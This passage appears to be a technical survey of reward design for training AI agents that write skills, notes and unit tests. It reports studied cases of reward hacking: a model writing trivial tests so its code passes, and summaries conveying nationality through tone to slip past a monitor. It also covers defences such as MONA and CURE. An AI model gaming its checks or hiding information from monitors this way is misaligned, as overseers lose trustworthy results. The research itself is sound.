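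Once an attempt succeeds, the writer's input includes an answer marked as correct, which it can copy into the skill to improve later attempts. Even if all attempts fail, it can list the wrong answers so that GPT-4o-mini avoids them. Vishe and colleagues report that accuracy on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and tool use, rose from 6.1% without skills to 41.8%. On WebWalker, which tests finding information across web pages, it rose from 2% to 26%. The gain on GAIA is much larger than CODESKILL or Skill-α achieved on any whole benchmark. But both of Skill-R1's gains come from repeated attempts with feedback on the same question, so they aren't evidence that the skills would help with new questions.

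A fairer comparison is with an untrained writer that goes through the same cycle of attempts and revisions. It reached 30.9% on GAIA and 19% on WebWalker, so training added 11 and 7 points. That gain can't come just from more attempts, but it could still come partly from leakage if training made the writer better at passing on answers.

### Keeping the test separate from the source

Skill-α hides the test query from the writer. On SpreadsheetBench and tau2-bench, the writer reads evidence from the same family of tasks as the query, but Shen and colleagues remove the query's own record at that step. On CL-Bench, the writer reads the document behind the question but not the question itself. An edit that stores the answer to a past task should therefore earn nothing, unless the hidden query happens to have the same answer. Developers want a skill to help with the next task of the same kind,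 and this reward comes close to measuring that.

The test still uses only one query from one family, so it can miss an edit that helps with that query but hurts on others. Shen and colleagues also trained the writer on a fixed collection of half-finished skills that GPT-4o had produced earlier, so it practised single edits and did not have to build on its own earlier ones. The final evaluation addresses both limitations by having the writer build each skill from start to finish and the executor use it on separate tasks.

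For the final evaluation, CODESKILL's writer builds its skill bank in two passes over the test tasks, so a skill could contain answers to the tasks it is tested on. To prevent this, the system records every task that contributed to a skill and hides the skill from the executor on those tasks. It keeps the record when the writer revises or merges skills, because a merged skill could otherwise contain the answer to a task without being hidden on it. The rule can't remove overlap between tasks. Two bug reports about the same software may share a cause, and a skill from one could reveal part of the solution to the other.

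Li and colleagues describe this exclusion for the final evaluation, but not for the training reward. In training, the system looks for a task that resembles the skill, and the task that produced the skill is likely to be a close match. Some of the rise in execution gain from 0.004 to 0.158 could therefore reflect skills that fit their own source tasks. The writer's instructions forbid repository names, exact file paths and other details of a single task, and the quality judge penalizes them. This makes it harder to store an answer outright, but a skill can still be too specific without naming anything. The improvement on the terminal problems is better evidence that the writer learned something general, because none of those problems appeared in training.

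### Written questions as a stand-in for later tasks

For notes about conversations, storing the answer is the purpose. The difficulty is that nobody knows yet what the question will be. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, addressed this by generating questions in advance. They trained a model with four billion parameters to keep notes on conversations that run over dozens of sessions. Before training, an expert model reads each session, along with related notes from earlier ones, and writes a set of questions with answers. During training, the writer produces several alternative sets of notes for the session. Another model answers the questions from each set, and a judge checks the answers. The reward is

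$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}]\cdot r_{\text{task}}\cdot(1 - \lambda\,\ell)$$

where *r*<sub>task</sub> is the share of questions answered correctly and ℓ is a penalty for length. The first factor is 0 if any output has an invalid format, so well-formatted notes earn nothing by themselves.

MemBuilder compares alternative notes on the same session using the same questions, rather than running a control without notes. If the answering model can answer a question from general knowledge, that question raises every score equally and cancels out in GRPO. The questions also come immediately after the session, so the writer gets feedback without waiting until the end of a long conversation.

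Unlike the compression rewards in SkillOS and Mem-α, the length penalty gives an empty notebook no bonus for brevity. For three of the four types of notes, it penalizes notes that are much shorter or much longer than those written by an expert model.

The weakness of this approach is that the writer learns to save what the expert model asks about. A passing remark about a peanut allergy may matter only when the user plans a dinner ten sessions later. If no question mentions the allergy, notes that omit it score just as well as notes that include it. Still, the results suggest that the questions were a reasonable substitute for later use. The writer was trained on conversations between users and an assistant from the LongMemEval benchmark. It then scored 84.2% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations between fictional people, and outperformed Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the same role.

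### Is it the advice or just the extra text?

A skill also makes the prompt longer, so comparing results with and without it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the extra text. Any set of numbered instructions might lead an executor to plan more carefully or check its work. The natural control is an irrelevant skill of similar length and format. If a skill about spreadsheets helps fix a broken Java build as much as a skill about Java does, the Java advice isn't responsible for the gain.

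CODESKILL's compliance score is a partial safeguard, since an executor can hardly follow rules for a different kind of task. Li and colleagues also ran the same system with an untrained Qwen3.5-4B as the writer, so that the executor received skills in the same format through the same search. Those skills were relevant but presumably of lower quality. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the executor, they barely changed the pass rate, from 29.3% to 29.7%, which suggests that text in the form of a skill was not enough to improve results. With GPT-5.4-mini as the executor, they raised it from 21.8% to 25.9%, while the trained writer's skills raised it to 31.6%. About four of the roughly ten points that GPT-5.4-mini gained with the trained writer's skills therefore did not require a trained writer. That part of the gain may have come from weak but relevant advice or just from the additional text.

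Additional text can also make an agent perform much worse. Shen and colleagues tested skills on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark they had not used in training. Skills that GPT-4o revised step by step from a fixed prompt lowered its average pass rate from 56.1% to 41.1%. On tasks involving a Twitter-like service, the rate fell from 61.8% to 6.6%. Skill-α's skills raised the average by only one point, to 57.1%, but every other method tested with GPT-4o lowered it.

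The rollback reward controls for additional text better than a comparison with an empty prompt does, because both runs normally include a skill. It still doesn't control for length fully, since most edits make the skill longer. The writer added a new section in 59% of its valid training actions. Shen and colleagues measured the finished skills from four methods, and the writer's were the longest, at about 3,000 tokens. But the reward did not simply favor length. Edits that removed a section beat the control 27% of the time, compared with 21% for edits that added one, although the writer removed sections in only 241 of nearly 16,000 actions.

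## How several rewards combine into one training signal

Most of these systems add several rewards into one number and give the heuristic ones small weights. In SkillOS, for example, the judge's score has a weight of 0.1. A reward with a small weight can still have a large effect, because GRPO trains on how each total compares with the others in its group, and that comparison can magnify a tiny difference.

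### A group of four

Suppose a writer produces four skills from the same record, and all four lead to the same task result. Only the judge's scores differ: 0.9 for the first skill and 0.7 for each of the others. At a weight of 0.1, the heuristic adds 0.09 to the first skill's reward and 0.07 to each of the others. These additions average 0.075, so the first skill is 0.015 above average and the others are 0.005 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0087, gives the first skill an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

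Now suppose the judge scores all four skills equally, but only one leads to success. The task rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are again +1.73 for one skill and −0.58 for each of the others. Training therefore reinforces the only skill that worked just as strongly as it reinforces one that the judge slightly preferred.

Lowering the weight to 0.01 doesn't help in the first group, because the differences between rewards and their standard deviation both become ten times smaller, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes the weight matter only when the rewards are almost identical. The weight works as intended only when the task results differ. If the judge prefers one of the three failed skills in the second group by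 the same margin, that skill's advantage is −0.55, and the other two get −0.59.

Without the division, the advantages are +0.015 and −0.005 in the first group and +0.75 and −0.25 in the second. The lone success then counts fifty times as much as the judge's preference. SkillOS, SAGE and Skill-R1 leave out the division. CODESKILL includes it, and Skill1 also normalises within each group. The same weight of 0.1 or 0.25 can therefore have quite different effects in different systems.

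### When attempts tie

If each of *G* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all have the same result is *p*<sup>*G*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. Such ties are rare for tasks of medium difficulty and common for tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

| Success rate | Ties in groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
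| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

When every attempt in a group earns the same outcome reward, that reward alone produces no update. Adding a heuristic reward makes the totals differ, so the group's entire update comes from the heuristic.

Ties are most common at the start of training on hard tasks and at the end of training on tasks that the agent has mastered. SkillOS is less prone to ties because its task reward averages over a chain of tasks. With nine scored tasks in each of eight chains, all 72 must succeed for the chains to tie at full marks. That almost never happens when the success rate is 90%, but happens about half the time when it is 99%.

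Leaving out the division also changes how much the model learns from the task reward. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), in large groups the division multiplies the effect of a small improvement in the success rate by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This factor is 2 for a task the agent solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time. The difference can be much smaller in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that, in groups of eight that produced an update, the average scaling factor was only 17% larger for the hardest problems than for easy ones.

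The division also doesn't correct the distortion caused by losing tied groups. On a hard task, the remaining groups each contain at least one success, so they make the task look easier than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO therefore underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard tasks, with or without the division. Heuristic rewards bring the tied groups back into training, but they can't supply the missing information about success.

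### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ties can let a small reward dominate some updates. A separate question is whether adding another reward changes the agent's best policy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose an agent writes a skill and then attempts a task with it. It succeeds 50% of the time with a polished skill and 60% of the time with a plain one. If the only reward is 1 for success, the agent does best by writing the plain skill. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for good-looking skills raises the polished skill's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7, above the plain skill's 0.6, so the agent now does best by writing the skill that succeeds less often.

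Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the added rewards that avoid this problem. The developer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state *s* to the next state *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition, known as potential-based shaping, never changes the best policy, even if the developer chooses the potentials badly. They also proved that any other added reward changes the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward.

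The proof works because the potentials cancel over a whole run. In the example, let *γ* be 1, and let the potential be 0.2 while the bank contains the polished skill and 0 otherwise, including after the run ends. The agent gains 0.2 when it writes the polished skill and loses 0.2 when the run ends. The expected totals are therefore the same as without the bonus, 0.5 for the polished skill and 0.6 for the plain one. The original one-off bonus lacks this form because no later step subtracts it.

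To use a potential over skill banks, a developer would have to score the whole bank after each edit and reward the writer for the change in that score. Deleting a good-looking skill would then subtract as much reward as adding it had given. The developer would also have to subtract whatever potential remained at the end of the chain. The compression reward in SkillOS, by contrast, rewards a short bank again on every turn and never subtracts that reward later.

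Potential-based shaping would do little for a system like SkillOS. Each chain starts with an empty bank and ends at the same potential, so when *γ* is 1, the shaping rewards add up to the same total in every chain and would cancel when GRPO subtracted the mean. Shaping is more useful in methods that learn to estimate the value of intermediate states, because they can learn from a step before the run ends. But the most informative potential would be the expected future success with a given bank, which the developer doesn't know.

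### Why a weighted sum can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The one-off bonus above is hackable because switching from the plain skill to the polished one raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers success from 60% to 50%.

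They proved that if the agent may choose among all policies, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

For a weighted sum, the expected total under a policy *π* is

$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + w\,J_{\text{heuristic}}(\pi)$$

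A weighted sum of task success and a heuristic reward ranks policies in the same order as task success alone only if the expected heuristic reward is a constant plus some multiple of expected task success. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because its expected contribution is the same for every policy. A judge's score or a reward for brevity almost certainly doesn't, in which case the sum is hackable at any positive weight. This means that some change of policy would raise the sum but lower task success, though training may never find that change.

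Lowering the heuristic's weight limits how much success the agent can give up and still increase its total reward. If the heuristic lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.05, it can add at most 0.05 to the total, so the policy with the highest expected total succeeds at most five percentage points less often than the most successful policy.

This limit applies only if training finds the policy with the highest expected sum. It may not, because dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. Training can also settle on a poor policy, as it did in Mem-α, where a larger compression weight reduced accuracy on one test by more than the reward for shorter notes could offset.

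### Lowering the weight

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on models that answer questions without using skills. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens.

The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In a similar run with a smaller model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues then tried weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the length reward for the larger model. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point under GRPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

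Ties may partly explain why the weight had little effect, since it doesn't matter when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. But the weight also had little effect under a method in which it still matters in tied groups, so ties can't be the full explanation. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize that keeping to the length limit is easier than answering correctly. A model can meet the limit just by writing less, so even a modest reward is enough to teach it to do so.

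### Normalising each reward separately

That other method is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at the chip maker Nvidia. Instead of adding the rewards and then normalising the total, GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

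Here *r*<sub>*k*,*i*</sub> is the reward of type *k* for attempt *i*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is its weight. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which contains many groups, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they no longer cancel in a tied group. The table compares the advantage of the best skill in each of the two groups of four.

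| Method | Skill preferred by the judge, all task results equal | Only successful skill, all judged equally |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| GRPO without the division | +0.015 | +0.75 |
| GDPO, before rescaling the batch | +0.17 | +1.73 |

The judge's preference now counts a tenth as much as success, matching its weight of 0.1. But if the attempts within every group in a batch tied on the task, the final rescaling would enlarge the heuristic differences again.

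GDPO also gives the heuristic more influence when task results differ. In the earlier example, where the judge prefers one of three failed skills, that skill's advantage is about 0.23 higher than the other failures' under GDPO, compared with 0.05 under GRPO. This happens because GDPO normalises each reward separately, which scales the rewards to the same spread even when one hardly varies. A developer who switches to GDPO would therefore need to choose the weights again.

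Liu and colleagues emphasize a different benefit of GDPO. With two attempts and two all-or-nothing rewards, if one attempt earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one. Another of their examples, in which they argue that GDPO gives a training signal and GRPO does not, is less convincing because neither does when the rewards have equal weights. The first reward is 1, 1 and 0 across three attempts and the second is 0, 0 and 1, so the totals that GRPO uses are equal and the normalised rewards that GDPO adds together cancel.

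In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for valid format. On a separate function-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs, training with GDPO gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may also have mattered, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When the calls in a group were equally correct, the division would have enlarged differences in format. This effect makes a judge's slight preference dangerous, but here it may have helped standard GRPO learn the format. Developers who leave out the division may therefore need to give a large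 weight to basic requirements such as valid commands, as Ouyang and colleagues do.

GDPO also did better than GRPO on most of the mathematics tests. In a coding experiment that rewarded passing tests, keeping responses short and writing programs that run without errors, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO wrote fewer overlong responses and fewer faulty programs. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that writes prompts for an image generator, which is closer to what an agent does when it writes skills.

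Verma (2026) reports in the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that a similar idea failed. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. The reward had five components: answer accuracy, a bonus for grounding answers in the search results, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Verma normalised each component separately, using a method also abbreviated GDPO but distinct from Nvidia's. None of the four versions did better than an agent trained on a single combined reward.

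According to Verma, the reward components were too closely related. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers better but also to search more, so the separate rewards partly cancelled out and weakened the signal from correct answers. The same could happen with skills, because a more thorough skill may be both more useful and longer. But the evidence is weak, because one version crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and a third had learned nothing when it stopped at about step 250.

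### Rewarding the heuristic only after success

Gating avoids some of these problems by removing the heuristic reward from failed attempts. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training method | Length reward given for | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
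| GRPO | All answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | All answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When every short answer earned the length reward, training left the model less accurate than it started, even with GDPO. With the gate, GDPO made the model more accurate and its answers much shorter. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. On the other four mathematics tests, gating changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. The gate also made the effect of the weight more predictable. The share of overlong answers rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25.

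Without a gate, training reward can rise while accuracy falls. Verma's search agent used a simple weighted sum of rewards, and by step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50 while its accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting responses off and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

Verma then multiplied the four heuristic components by a gate that depends on *f*, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the correct one:

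$$g(f) = \frac{f}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for an answer that scores 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because the gate rises gradually, an agent still earns some reward for good searching when its answer is only partly correct. An agent trained without the gate did worse, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them.

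This gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent that fails after a dozen pointless searches gets the same reward as one that fails after a single search. If nearly every attempt fails, the agent learns almost nothing from the heuristics. Verma recommends starting with imitation, partial credit or easier tasks when this happens. CODESKILL avoids this problem by leaving its quality score ungated.

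Gating solves the problem with ties when all attempts fail, but not when all succeed. If all four attempts fail, none earns the heuristic reward, so the group produces no update. If all four succeed, all can earn it, and GRPO again gives the judge's favorite an advantage of +1.73. This is mostly harmless when the heuristic reward is for brevity, since the model learns to prefer the shorter of several correct answers. It is riskier when the reward is for skills, because success on one task doesn't show that the skill will help with the next. A gate also doesn't prevent a large bonus from favoring a less successful method, as the arithmetic for SAGE showed.

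### Fading the heuristic out

A developer could also start with a heuristic reward and gradually lower its weight to zero. The heuristic would help while successes were rare, and by the end only task success would count. SkillOS and CODESKILL both use fixed weights, and Liu and colleagues changed the weight only between runs, so none of these experiments tests whether lowering the weight during training works.

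Heuristic rewards can level off early, as judged quality did in CODESKILL and the length reward did in the smaller mathematics model. By that point, the agent may have little left to learn from the heuristic. But as the agent masters its tasks, ties become more common, so a heuristic with a fixed weight determines more of the updates.

How to fade out the heuristic reward depends on the normalisation. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, gradually lowering the reward's weight has almost no effect in tied groups. At a weight of 0.01, the output the judge scores highest still has an advantage of about +1.73, and the heuristic keeps its influence in these groups until the weight is practically zero. Without that division, or with GDPO's separate normalisation of each reward, the influence shrinks with the weight.

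Removing a reward also doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. If a writer has learned to add polished but useless sections, outcome reward will discourage them only if they cause failures often enough to affect training. On tasks that the executor nearly always solves, all the samples in most groups will get the same outcome reward, so without the heuristic reward those groups produce no update.

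## Reward hacking when an early output decides a later reward

Without the heuristic rewards, the agent is rewarded only for task success. This is safe as long as the agent can't change how the developer measures success, but a coding agent whose code is graded with its own tests can do this by writing tests that bad code would pass.

Researchers have seen models learn to exploit this kind of reward during training, whereas many of the exploits described earlier are only possibilities inferred from how the rewards are calculated.

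### Tests that bad code can pass

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this with a two-step task. Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a simple programming problem and writes ten unit tests for it. It then sees the problem and these tests and writes the code. The tests are an artifact, but the model uses them only once and never stores them for other problems.

A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash gives each test 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. It does not score whether the ten tests together cover the problem. The test reward has a weight of 0.1. The code reward is the share of the model's own tests that the code passes, minus a penalty for length. A separate set of high-quality tests, not used in training, measures whether the code works.

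Suppose the model writes ten correct and varied tests, and its code passes seven of them. Leaving aside the length penalty and a small bonus for supplying ten tests, it earns 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If it instead writes ten correct tests that almost any program would pass, it earns 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Even if a judge gave the easy tests no points, the model would still earn more by writing them (1.0 rather than 0.8).

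The model learned this strategy through ordinary reinforcement learning. After 300 to 400 training steps, it was making fewer obvious mistakes in its code, but its tests had begun to cover fewer kinds of input. In one problem, the code had to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text, and every test the model wrote used either a single word or an empty text. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, all ten tests used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the code often returned a constant.

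Ten identical tests passed the judge because each one was valid and correct. Over ten training runs, the ordinary method reached a high training reward, but its code did badly on the separate tests. The transcripts show that reward hacking caused this gap, which is called decoupling.

Two features of the experiment probably made the hack more likely. The length penalty of 0.002 per character took between 0.2 and 1.0 off the reward for a typical answer, which is a lot when passing every test earns 1. Trivial tests allow very short code, which reduces the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They acknowledge that this affects what the model tries during training. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can teach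 a model to cheat, but not how often a coding agent with normal instructions would learn to do so.

### Cutting the link between the steps

The hack depends on how training assigns credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it, so good results in the second step reinforce the tests from the first. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, breaks that link. It treats each step as if it were a complete run and reinforces it only for the reward given at that step. Ignoring discounting, the reward that trains the test-writing step is

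$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{tests}} + r_{\text{code}}, \qquad R_{\text{MONA}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{tests}}$$

The code-writing step still learns from *r*<sub>code</sub> under both methods. The "approval" in the name is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, made without seeing what happens. Here the judge's score for the tests is used as the approval, so both methods train on the same rewards and differ only in which steps each reward reinforces.

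In the example above, both sets of tests now earn 0.1, so the model no longer gains at the first step from making the second step easy. With MONA, the model reached a lower training reward but wrote code that passed more of the separate tests. For the sorting problem, it called Python's sorting function.

A weaker incentive to write easy tests remains, because the judge doesn't reward coverage and the correct output is easier to predict for simple inputs. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found this trade-off in models that had not been trained to write tests. When the models wrote tests without seeing the faulty program, they predicted the correct output more often, but their tests rarely exposed an error. They found more errors when they tried to break a faulty program, but often got the expected output wrong. MONA's model did not drift towards easy tests,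 although this incentive could have led it to.

Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler environment to test whether MONA removes the incentive to hack or keeps the agent from discovering the hack. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. When training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA taught it to stop. That agent had already discovered the hack, so the result supports the view that MONA removes the incentive.

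*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data released with the original study and found that the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and the MONA agent in none. Putting a box in front of the camera, like writing the trivial tests, is an early action that changes how the developer measures later success, although the box isn't an artifact the agent writes.

### A summary with hidden information

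The early output in *MONA*'s loan experiment is closer to the notes agents keep. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a loan application and writes a summary of the relevant facts. In the next step, it sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. The developer doesn't want nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor, another frozen copy of the model, penalizes summaries that mention or hint at it.

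The applications are synthetic, and the "correct" decisions are deliberately biased. They always follow the applicant's nationality but match whether income exceeds expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit, and the monitor almost never penalized it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, which meant the application should be accepted, the summary described these finances favorably. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English, the summary described them as leaving very little money to spare. Across many applications, changing the nationality greatly reduced this model's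 reward but hardly affected that of the model trained with MONA, which stayed near the limit.

These experiments show that a reward for the final decision can teach a model to put information into a summary that its developer wanted to keep out. There is weaker evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

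The summary is an artifact, like Mem-α's notes, although the agent discards it after one decision. In most notes, extra information that helps later is welcome, so the loan result matters most when a developer wants notes to omit something, such as private details, and tries to enforce this with a monitor while also rewarding later success.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried giving the second step to a frozen model. They kept MONA's short horizon but based the approval for each summary on the loan decision the frozen model made after reading it. The hack came back because the agent learned which tone made the frozen model accept or reject an application. Freezing the executor, as SkillOS and CODESKILL do, therefore doesn't stop the model that writes the skills from exploiting the measure of success through the executor's behavior. Those systems are less exposed when an environment checks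 the result, because a skill can't change the environment's criteria for success. The risk is greater where the check is loose, as in SkillOS's training on WebShop, where purchases that are only partly right can pass.

### What a shorter horizon gives up

SAGE, CODESKILL and Skill-α all reward a skill for results that come after the agent writes it. MONA rules out using these later results to reward the step that writes the skill. To train a skill writer with MONA, a developer would have to reward each skill for its predicted usefulness, which would bring back the problem of models over-optimizing a judge's score.

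The agent would also miss useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer would not approve it in advance. An agent that writes skills might likewise find odd-looking instructions that happen to suit a particular executor, and MONA would give it no reason to keep them. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

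A compromise is to count rewards from a few future steps. In Camera Dropbox, extending this horizon generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, a longer horizon was safe. But a developer would rarely know in advance how many steps a hack requires.

Heath tested approval from a learned model, which is more realistic than the exact calculation in the original Camera Dropbox experiment. One classifier predicted how likely each action was to belong to intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best version never hacked, but it did what the developer wanted in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment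 used about a million. The agent had barely learned the task, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding experiment, the model could still read its own tests at the second step and write code that returned the ten expected outputs one by one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect if each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

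### Training a coder and a test writer together

MONA keeps the model's own tests as the measure of its code and changes how the reward is credited to each output. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the code on other tests. In its system, CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. CURE runs every program on the model's tests and on reliable tests that come with the dataset. Each program's reward is the number of dataset tests it passes, so the model can't raise the reward for its code by writing easier tests.

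The harder question is how to reward the tests. An obvious choice is to give 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, where a correct program is one that passes all the dataset tests. But a test that every program passes would then earn the full reward, and such tests are easy to write. CURE also considers the incorrect programs. If *W* is the number of incorrect programs for a problem and *w* is the number of these that pass a given test, the test earns

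$$R = \begin{cases} W - w & \text{if every correct program passes} \\ -w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table compares the two rewards for a problem with six correct and ten incorrect programs.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but too easy | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and demanding | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
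| Wrong answer that some incorrect programs give | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Wrong answer that no program gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CURE gives a test that accepts everything no more reward than one that rejects everything. Only a demanding test gets a positive reward, which rises with each incorrect program it catches.

After 100 training steps with the simple reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of the model's correct tests and 14.7% of its faulty ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's reward. The simple reward made the tests more permissive, but they did not become trivial as they did in the *MONA* experiment. One likely reason is that the coder never benefited from weak tests.

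CURE raised the share of tests with correct expected outputs by an average of 37.8 percentage points over five coding benchmarks and two model sizes. The tests could have become easier, so using them to choose among candidate programs gives better evidence of whether they improved. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 16 programs for each problem and picked the one that passed the most tests. When a four-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests, accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average than when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs both times, so the gain suggests that the CURE-trained model's tests better separated good programs from bad ones.

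They also used tests from this trained model as the reward for training another model to code. The coder improved about as much as with the dataset's tests. As in *MONA*, generated tests decided the coder's reward, but here a separate model wrote them. That model had already finished training, so it received no reward when the code passed.

### Rewards that set the two against each other

The test writer in CURE sees only the problem, so it can't look for mistakes in a particular program. A model that reads its own code while writing the tests could write more targeted tests, but it could also write trivial ones, because the reward for code that passes could offset any penalty on the tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion and avoid it by training two separate models. The coder gets more reward when its program passes the tests, and the test writer gets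 more when the program fails.

Opposing rewards alone could produce tests that are wrong or impossible, since every program fails a test with a wrong answer. Code-A1 therefore runs each test on a reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat another test in the set, and replaces wrong expected outputs with the correct ones. The ban on repeats would have blocked the ten identical tests in the *MONA* experiment. The test writer must also produce exactly five tests, and its reward is

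$$R_T = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,D$$

*V* is the share of tests that are valid as written. When the system has no earlier tests for the problem, the difficulty score *D* is the share of the new tests that the program fails. Five valid tests earn 0.5 if the program passes them all and 0.8 if it fails three. A larger weight on validity would make trivial tests more attractive.

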